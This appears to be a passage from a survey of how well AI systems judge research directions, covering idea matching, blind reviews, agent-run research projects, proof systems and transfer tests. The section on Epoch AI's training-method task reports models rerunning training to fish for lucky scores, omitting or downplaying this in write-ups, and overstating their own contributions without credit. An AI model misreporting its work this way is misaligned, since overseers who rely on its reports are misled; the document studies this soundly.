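Both models match problems far more often than approaches, but so do people, because there are many ways to tackle one problem. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on plans. Llama 4 Scout stays between about 23% and 34% on all four parts, with no steady decline. The conclusion that models find the right problems and then miss the approaches therefore fits DeepSeek-V4-Flash much better than Llama 4 Scout.

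One example concerns language models made of many "experts", only a few of which work on each word. On a small device, the experts don't all fit in memory, and loading them is slow. A 2026 paper's approach was to train the part of the model that selects experts to prefer those already loaded. One proposal by Qwen3.8-27B left the model unchanged and used the topic of the request to predict which experts to load in advance. Another Qwen proposal matched the paper's approach. The comparison does not show that loading experts in advance is worse.

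Telling the agents more about their field did little to bring their ideas closer to human ones. Some agents received only a description of the field, some an assigned topic, and some a list of the field's most common tasks and methods. Others had a topic and could also read earlier agents' proposals. Assigning a topic made the proposals' sources much more varied, in some cases up to three times as varied as those of the human papers, but hardly made the ideas more similar to human ones. The list of common tasks and methods gave agents the fullest view of the field, but their proposals had the lowest citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons.

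DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that could read earlier proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods in people's research, weighted by how common each was. But they covered only half of the combinations of task and method.

Models may instead favour ideas that connect or combine existing work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, found four to eight earlier works that probably led to each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23% and 39% proposed to combine or unify existing methods, compared with 5% for humans.

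The instructions probably encouraged this by telling the models to look for gaps across the papers provided. The original papers followed no such instructions and may have started from a failed experiment or a puzzling result. The models' ideas were not always vaguer than those in the human papers. On an automatic rating of how precisely each idea identified an obstacle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 out of 3 and the human papers averaged 2.56.

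### Whether a mismatch means poor judgement

An original idea would also fail to match what a field did next. Even among human papers, an average of about 95% have an approach that no other paper in the comparison shares. The AI proposals did not simply repeat old work. In the field of automated research, earlier papers already contained 10% of the content of the 2026 papers, by the same weighted measure, but only 4% to 6% of the content of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals.

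Zhong and colleagues accept that matching reflects what a community chose and does not measure merit. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or weak ideas, they had 11 experienced reviewers judge 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told the source. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. Each document received two reviews. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

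| | Human papers | All AI proposals | Matched AI proposals | Unmatched AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The AI proposals scored 20 points lower than research by people on expected success, but only 4 points lower on presentation. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals with a match and 26 for those without. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker research directions, and that the low rate of matching reflects a lack of research taste.

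The gap in expected success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers, like Scientific Judge, read abstracts that could reveal the results. For example, the abstract of the paper on loading experts reports that its method increased the reuse of experts by 26%. Zhong and colleagues removed results from the summaries that accompanied the abstracts, but they don't say they did the same for the abstracts.

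Comparing matched with unmatched AI proposals avoids this problem, since neither group had results to report. The unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower on expected success and 4.7 lower on feasibility, but only 1.2 lower overall and 0.3 lower on contribution. With 48 proposals in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance. About a third of the widening in the expected-success gap came from the human papers, which scored higher without a match than with one.

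The reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews, and the human papers in 39%. Recognising the AI proposals may have lowered their scores, but recognition does not always have this effect. The physicists who rated project plans for Liu and colleagues recognised 79% of the AI plans and still rated them as highly as the human ones.

Even a perfectly blind review would rely on experts to predict how untested ideas would turn out, and such predictions proved unreliable when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas of this kind. Carrying out a sample of the unmatched proposals would better test whether people had overlooked something.

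Models that matched more human ideas did not generally receive higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models with the fewest matches, yet its overall rating of 46.9 was the highest of any model and close to the human papers' 49.5. It scored above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though the review included only 16 proposals from each model. Vague proposals may match more easily because a general statement of a problem fits more papers.

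The six models were mostly small or cheap ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems. The oldest, Llama 4 Scout, also lowered the average. Without it, the other five score slightly higher than the human papers on presentation, but still 17 points lower on expected success.

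## How AI systems choose and pursue directions in actual research

Si and colleagues had people carry out an AI system's ideas, and Zhong and colleagues studied proposals that nobody carried out. A system that does the research itself has to keep making judgements after writing the proposal. For example, it has to judge whether an experiment failed because the idea is wrong or only because the test was too small, and whether a proof with one missing step is nearly complete or has made no real progress.

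These judgements are about how to approach a problem rather than which problem to choose. A mathematician can choose a famous conjecture in a minute and then spend years looking for a workable approach. In most tests of whole research projects so far, people have chosen the problem, so the results mainly show how well AI systems choose and change their approach.

### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a problem that people had recently solved, without letting them see the solution (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a technique for post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a language model particular skills, and beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

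The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model that learns from maths or programming problems usually gets only a score for each attempt, which tells it little about where it went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed, to give the model much more detailed guidance. Epoch AI measured success as a share of SDPO's gain:

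share = (new method − existing method) ÷ (SDPO − existing method)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have a share of 15%.

Sol's share was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

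When the models struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised that these reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described new mechanisms in detail, even though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Anyone who used the write-ups to decide what to follow up would have chosen badly.

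Two newer models, which had probably seen SDPO described in their training data, did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several negative results, even though people had already shown that the method worked.

This was a single task, and the standard was a method that had worked well enough to be published, which most human projects would also fall short of. Without people working on the same task with the same budget, the 15% can't show how the models compare with a typical researcher.

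Stronger models seem to try bolder changes when they are trying to improve one measured score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable added new ideas to the best existing program. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do this, and got most of their gains on an older program by shortening the training schedule. The AI company Prime Intellect also found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose, but none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

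### Two papers that expert reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task with no single score to improve. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question from each of two unpublished conference submissions. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra processors for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would any other submission.

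One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it learned from.

| | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
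| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen what to report after seeing the results. The detector paper argued that no useful warning signal exists inside the model, because the few signals the agent tried did not work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a huge leap. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

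Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents had trouble deciding which hypotheses to keep. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours because it saw some positive results from the first. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left.

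Many of these early tests were too small to justify such decisions. Suppose three approaches would all work, but a small test detects a working approach only 30% of the time. An agent that drops an approach after one failed test would reject all three 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the tests detected a working approach 80% of the time, the agent would reject all three less than 1% of the time. The agents also began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so hasty rejections tended to leave them with the least interesting one.

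The agents settled on a direction too early and then stuck to it for too long. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer even raised Nguyen's main objection, that failures with six hand-designed signals don't show that no signal would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

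The AI reviewer's verdicts are not clear evidence of good judgement that the agents wasted. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The verdicts were also too mild, since most were "weak reject".

A second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems, though this agent found a more realistic dataset. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

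Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led them to write up negative results when reporting failure would have been better. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

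### Who sets the direction inside AI companies

AI can speed up research a good deal without doing whole projects well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

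Accounts differ on how much people still direct the research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic has said that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction (reported in The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*).

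Both could be true, because counting decisions gives a small choice the same weight as a large one. If a researcher picks a project and an agent then makes 19 choices about how to carry it out, the researcher has made 5% of the decisions, but all the others depend on that one.

### Patching one gap in a proof

An agent gets clearer feedback from a mathematical proof than from an experiment, because chance can affect an experiment's result but not whether a proof has a gap. Agents still have trouble telling when a gap means they should change approach.

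For *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, for open problems they would like an AI system to attempt. In their system, one model writes a proof and another criticises it, in repeated rounds. The writer can also consult other models or have a program check a calculation. The critic remembers earlier rounds, but the system wipes its memory every three rounds. A proof counts as finished only if a critic with no memory of the proof also accepts it.

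The mathematicians supplied 30 problems and have reviewed 21 of the answers. They judged five to be complete solutions and two to be promising but not yet fully checked. Eight more made useful partial progress, four made little or none, and two solved an easier problem than the mathematician had intended. The critic can't easily catch such a misreading, because it works from the same interpretation of the question as the writer. Schmitt and colleagues used feedback to improve the system between runs, so these figures don't measure a single fixed version.

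Schmitt and colleagues afterwards used GPT-5.5-Pro to score each round's progress from the logs. The system came close to solving some problems only after several rounds of criticism, while on others it kept repairing the same gap without getting closer to a complete proof. They suggest running several attempts in parallel to explore different strategies, but a single attempt cost about $213. They also warn that the scores are only one model's reading of the logs. And since nobody asked the system to estimate its progress while it was working, the scores can't show whether it could have done so accurately.

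The critics' verdicts are better evidence on that question. Schmitt and colleagues also entered the system in FirstProof, a challenge with ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Expert referees accepted its answers to six of them, with at most minor revisions. On another problem, the critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven versions of a proof, while the fresh critics rejected all of them. The referees agreed with the fresh critics that the proof was incomplete. A critic that follows an argument through many revisions may accept flawed arguments too easily, much as a plausible solution seemed to mislead the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. But one fresh critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim, and on another problem the critics rejected every version of an answer that the referees accepted.

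### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

These problems varied in difficulty and importance because they came from whoever answered a request. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Thomas Bloom chose problems more deliberately. He runs a website that collects the problems of the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős, and he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom calls the list a personal and subjective judgement, and seven of the problems concern a single topic, Sidon sets.

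Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four, two earlier GPT models and two versions of Claude Fable, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts.

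| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

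Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300, and the other four models failed on both. The difference between the models is therefore probably real, whereas a score of two against zero could easily have been luck if each model had made only one attempt.

Knowing in advance which problems a model can solve would also save a lot of money. At $300 for each failure, one attempt at all 68 problems costs about $20,000. Trying only problems 74 and 126 would have cost $465. More attempts do not easily make up for not knowing, since Astra failed in all 172 of its completed attempts at 56 other problems that it tried repeatedly.

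Success rates depend heavily on how people choose the problems. Adamczewski ran models on mostly little-studied conjectures about integer sequences, and they resolved about 30%. Bloom chose the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems that remained after other AI systems had worked through the site. Earlier in the year, AI systems had solved three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart. Those three could not be on Bloom's list, so the 3% success rate on it understates how many important Erdős problems AI had been able to solve by then. The requirement to write proofs in Lean may lower the score further, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

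Adamczewski and Bloom stress that the test measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it. A model that proves a conjecture on its own has to find such lemmas, so the test partly measures how well it chooses a line of attack. Astra found more than one line of attack on some problems. On a first reading, its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

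### A nose for progress

The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI systems were still weak at judging lines of attack in the summer of 2026. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he compares the search for a proof to a tree in which every step offers several ways to continue. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can try many branches that a person would consider unpromising. People have to rely on what Gowers calls a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which lets them ignore most of the tree.

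Speed might not be enough without judgement. If a proof takes eight steps with ten options at each, there are 100 million possible routes. Someone who can rule out eight of the ten options at every step has only 256 left. Without that judgement, a machine that becomes a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

Gowers applies this to the search for mathematical examples. Machines are well suited to trying standard examples one after another or picking one at random. Other methods need more judgement. A mathematician may leave an object almost unspecified and work out from the attempted proof what properties it must have, or may make a guess, find out why it fails and improve it. With both methods, it is important to notice when the work is leading nowhere.

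Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro and often received approaches that seemed promising at first but much less so after some thought. He also received claimed reductions of the question to a narrower one, sometimes five of them without obvious progress. In a study of 100 conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues similarly found that a model mistook such reductions for proofs.

One reason may be that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples of promising and unpromising directions to learn from. Gowers admits that people can't learn much from other mathematicians' dead ends either, but says they learn by doing research themselves. Models also learn from their own attempts during reinforcement learning, but the usual reward depends only on the final result, so it doesn't show which branch they should have abandoned. Gowers suggests also penalising a model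 for exploring too many dead ends.

This account is based on personal experience and on the reactions of other experts, who often found that an AI solution was less novel than it first seemed. Gowers considers it hard to test, because a deep idea that seems to be a model's own may have come from the literature. He expected models to improve quickly, perhaps gaining this ability within a year or two. He would be convinced by a proof whose method was as surprising as that of the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem.

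### Who chose the problem and who steered the proof

People had singled out the most famous problems that AI solved in 2026 long before any model could attempt them. These include the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was found using Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These successes are strong evidence that AI can find proofs and counterexamples, but mathematicians decided that the problems were worth solving. Braverman holds that only people can decide what matters to them, which would leave that decision to people in any case.

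It is harder to tell who steered the approach. Some accounts leave little doubt. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from Gowers. In the Erdős tests, nobody guided the models once they had started. For many announced results, however, no one has published the prompts and conversations behind them, a point the mathematician Terence Tao made in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise. The people who worked on these results were probably skilled mathematicians, so their insight may have guided the search to an unknown extent.

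Competition can also influence which problems AI systems are set to work on. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, recounts that in September Tristan Buckmaster announced a result, obtained with Alpöge, about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The result shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The next day, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The circumstances are disputed, and Buckmaster has accused OpenAI of misconduct. Some mathematicians now worry that even a rumour about a promising problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it, which would give researchers a reason to keep their best problems to themselves.

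*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published that same week, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but warn that AI companies' goals differ profoundly from those of mathematicians.

In his lecture, Tao also raised a problem with inferring good judgement from these successes. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he said, so nobody outside the companies knows how many problems their models attempted. Ten solutions would mean a success rate of 50% if a company had tried 20 problems and 1% if it had tried 1,000. The companies often don't disclose the computing costs either. A model that could tell which problems it could solve might therefore produce the same list of solved problems as one that attempted everything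 on a much larger budget.

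## Transfer between fields, tasks and periods

A model that chooses good research problems in mathematics might choose poor ones in biology, or in mathematics five years later. It might also be good at comparing finished papers but poor at planning experiments. Most tests of transfer use models trained for a single task, because with these researchers know what the training contained and can change one thing at a time.

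### What a transfer test needs

Tong and colleagues trained a version of Scientific Judge, their citation predictor, on computer-science papers alone. With 30 billion parameters, it then picked the more cited of two physics papers 70.9% of the time. That figure means little without two others. The same model scored 64.4% on these pairs before any training, so it already had most of this ability. After training on pairs from every field, including physics, it scored 81.2%, which shows how much more it could have learned. The share of the possible gain that carried over is

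(trained elsewhere − untrained) ÷ (trained in the field − untrained)

which here is (70.9 − 64.4) ÷ (81.2 − 64.4), or 39%.

Testing transfer between fields requires three scores: one from the untrained model, one from a model trained in another field, and one from a model trained in the target field. All three must come from the same questions and have the same chance level. The scores here are order-consistent, meaning that the model must choose the right option in both orders of presentation, so independent guessing scores 25%. Many studies leave out one of the three. Without the untrained score, ability that the model always had looks like transfer. If the score from the target field is missing, readers can't distinguish a failure to transfer from a field that is hard to predict.

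### From computer science to other fields

Training on computer science raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score on the whole test from 69.7% to 76.4%, while training on all fields raised it to 82.7%. But about a quarter of the test pairs are from computer science. The table leaves them out and combines the results for mathematics, physics and the other fields.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields | Share transferred |
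|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4) | 58.1% | 66.8% | 76.9% | 46% |
| Qwen3 (30) | 68.5% | 74.3% | 82.4% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 45.9% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 50.9% | 71.5% | 76.9% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 59.8% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 63.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 101% |

The largest Qwen2.5 model did as well on mathematics and physics without training on any pairs from those fields as it did after training on all of them. Without those pairs, the two Qwen3 models, which Tong and colleagues feature most, kept less than half of the gain from training.

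Some of this transfer has nothing to do with science, because a model that learns to ignore the order of the papers will probably do so in every field. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 started from similar scores and transferred very different shares. Size may matter, since the larger Qwen3 uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. But each figure comes from one training run, so the difference could also come from the model family or the run.

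Tong and colleagues also gave their all-field models 160 pairs of biology preprints. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 65.0% to 70.6% and the smaller one from 53.1% to 56.3%. These gains of nine and five pairs could be due to chance. Both models scored well below their results on the main test, even though the citation gaps were wider, with the winning paper cited at least four times as often as the other. There was no model trained on biology preprints to show how high the scores could have gone. The training data also included some quantitative biology, so the field was not entirely new to the models.

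### From management to other social sciences

The ability to predict journal tiers transferred much less well than the ability to predict citations. Gong and colleagues tested models that had been trained to sort management pitches into four tiers on pitches from seven other social sciences. The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, where guessing scores 25%.

| Field | Untrained | Trained on management | Trained in the field | Share transferred |
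|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 24.5% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 49% |
| Economics | 25.5% | 38.0% | 69.5% | 28% |
| Sociology | 28.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 28% |
| Business and finance | 28.5% | 31.5% | 53.5% | 12% |
| Public administration | 23.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 5% |
| Psychology | 31.5% | 30.0% | 85.5% | −3% |
| Communication | 31.5% | 29.0% | 67.5% | −7% |
| Average | 27.6% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 15% |

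Each field has 200 pitches, so every score is uncertain by six or seven points either way. Only political science, economics and sociology show clear transfer. Two smaller models transferred 21% and 22% on average. In mathematics, by contrast, one set of weights for all subfields predicted which theorems people single out about as well as a separate set for each subfield did.

The psychology result supports the suspicion that topics reveal the tiers there, because a model trained on management journals would not learn which psychology topics belong in which tier.

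Misplaced boundaries between tiers may account for some of the loss. In all seven fields, the management-trained models used "strong" too often and "limited" too rarely. Having the models compare pairs of pitches would have shown whether they could still rank the ideas.

GPT-4.1, the largest model that Gong and colleagues trained on management, averaged 37.9% in the other fields. They conclude that larger models transfer more judgement from one field to another. However, they give no score for GPT-4.1 in those fields before the training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 34% there without such training. Much of GPT-4.1's lead may therefore predate its training on management.

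### Predicting results in other fields

Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two language-processing methods would do better, then tested it on 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The version that answers directly improved from 3.6% to 45.7%, the best version reached 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Fixed but arbitrary preferences would score 50%, so more consistent answers could explain the trained model's entire rise. Besides the field, the test changed the dates of the papers reporting the results (all 2024 or later) and the model that wrote the descriptions, and it allowed near-ties.

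Their results on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected are stronger evidence. The best version scored 67.5%, which is higher than arbitrary preferences would produce, whereas the untrained model scored 20.1% even with reasoning. The system that Wen and colleagues trained for these pairs scored 77%, but it used a much larger model and searched the literature, so its score is only a rough ceiling. These pairs also come from AI research, so they test transfer to new topics and descriptions more than transfer to another science.

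The version that did best on these pairs explains its choice before making it. On the original leaderboards it had trailed the version that answers directly, but on the new pairs it scored 67.5% against 63.4%. The quality of its explanations probably doesn't account for the lead, because they were superficial and a version with more coherent explanations scored 61.8%.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether calibration and ranking transfer separately in biology. Its models read up to 16 experimental results and state the probability that a related hypothesis is true. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. Igoe and colleagues trained a judge on two of these areas at a time and tested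 it on the third. The judge's calibration carried over, but its improved ability to rank hypotheses did not. It kept 70% of the possible improvement in Brier score for drug effects but only 26% for genetic variants.

The calibration may have carried over only because of how Igoe and colleagues built the test. In every area, exactly half of the hypotheses are true, and the untrained models gave probabilities that were too low on average. A model could correct much of this error by learning that half of all hypotheses are true, which also holds in the area it had not seen. Real success rates vary much more. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, for example, settled only a tenth of the conjectures it had chosen itself.

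### Citations, reviews and online attention

A judge trained on citations can also predict other kinds of success. Tong and colleagues tested theirs on 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, where the better paper is the one that reviewers rated higher, and on 599 pairs ranked by Altmetric score, which measures attention in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. Citation training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 76.8% to 88.5% on the ICLR pairs and from 78.1% to 86.3% on the Altmetric pairs.

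Good papers may do well on all three measures, or papers on popular topics may. The reviews are the better evidence for quality, because reviewers read the work and score it before it has gathered most of its citations. But these pairs were unusually easy. Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings and removed those on which reviewers disagreed most. The typical gap between the papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. An abstract may be enough to tell a very strong submission from a very weak one, and the untrained model already did so for three quarters of the pairs. Many ICLR papers are also preprints, so some may have appeared in the training data with their citation labels.

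The judge would probably do much worse on close decisions, because reviewers' scores for accepted NeurIPS papers were almost unrelated to later citations.

The judge's success at predicting online attention suggests that at least part of what it learned concerns popularity. Tong and colleagues say that Altmetric scores measure attention, not scientific quality. Pairs on which reviews and citations conflict would be more informative, such as a well-reviewed paper with few citations and a poorly reviewed one with many. If the judge nearly always chose the more cited paper, its high score on the ICLR pairs would be little evidence that it can judge quality.

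### From tiers to pairs, and from long pitches to short ones

Gong and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only to name a pitch's tier, but its accuracy at choosing the better of two pitches also rose, from 76.0% to 84.3%, so the training transferred to a new format. It was right on 78.7% of the pairs from neighbouring tiers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, training raised its score by 0.17 for choosing between pitches and by about 0.40 for placing them in tiers. Less than half of the gain carried over, probably because choosing between two pitches doesn't require knowing where the boundaries between tiers lie.

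Gong and colleagues also cut the pitches to 40–60 words, leaving little more than the research question. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano had scored about equally well on the full pitches, at 55.0% and 57.5%. On the shortened pitches, GPT-4.1 fell to 49.2%, a drop that chance could explain, and kept 81% of its lead over guessing. GPT-4.1-nano fell to 33.3% and kept only 26% of its lead.

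The small model may have relied on details of framing and wording that the short statements leave out. Short statements also contain less information, so even an excellent judge might do worse with them. Training a model on short statements would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

### From older papers to newer ones

Gong and colleagues checked whether a judge goes out of date by training the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and testing it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 22.5% before training and 58.3% after training on recent articles. Training on the older articles produced 68% of the gain from training on recent ones. The older training set was a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

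A change in the standard for "exceptional" could account for most of the rest of the gap. The model trained on older articles gave that label to roughly 45 pitches when only 30 were exceptional, so at least about 15 of those answers were wrong. In total, it made only 14 more mistakes than the model trained on recent articles. Unless the recent model also overused the label, the older one may have ranked the pitches nearly as well but set the boundary for "exceptional" too low. Correcting the boundary would require recent examples, because only they show how far the standard has moved.

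Tong and colleagues tested their citation judges on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, a year later than any paper in the training data. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 83.1%, about the same as on the main test, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 81.5% to 73.9%. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and these versions of Qwen3 in the summer of 2025, so Qwen3 may have had more information about what interested researchers that year. Its score did not depend on prior exposure to the papers, because it still scored 81.4% on those that appeared after its release.

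This is not quite a forecast, however. The training papers date from 2024 or earlier, but Tong and colleagues apparently collected their citation counts in December 2025 or later. The labels therefore include citations from 2025, which would not have been available to anyone training a judge at the end of 2024.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. If the benefits carried over to questions whose answers a computer can't check, research judgement might improve as a by-product.

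In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled test of this kind of transfer, although it measures the quality of ordinary chatbot answers, not research judgement. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 maths problems, rewarding each correct answer, and another on 5,000 open-ended requests, using rewards from a model that predicts what people prefer.

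| Test | Untrained | Trained on maths | Trained on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

Training on maths gave 45% of the possible gain on one open-ended test and 71% on the other, while training on open-ended requests gave 93% of the possible gain in maths. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did about as well on the open-ended tests as the one trained on maths. The untrained model had not yet learned to act as a chatbot, so some of what transferred may be the habit of answering clearly. Another language model judged the open-ended answers.

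No one seems to have run a comparable test of research judgement, such as testing whether rewarding a model for correct proofs makes it better at judging which conjectures matter. The results on TASTE are not encouraging, because two of the strongest general models predicted safety researchers' preferences only about as well as chance.

### From judging ideas to steering research

A good judge might help a model to propose research. Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and writes several ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares the ideas in pairs, and training rewards those that win most often. Three other language models, asked which ideas would be cited more, chose those of the larger Scientific Thinker over those of the same model before training in 81.5% of cases. Most of this improvement did not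 depend on the judge's citation training, because the win rate was still 73.0% when a model without that training served as the judge. The evaluation used the same standard that the judge had learned, and nobody carried out the ideas, so the result does not show that Scientific Thinker would choose better projects.

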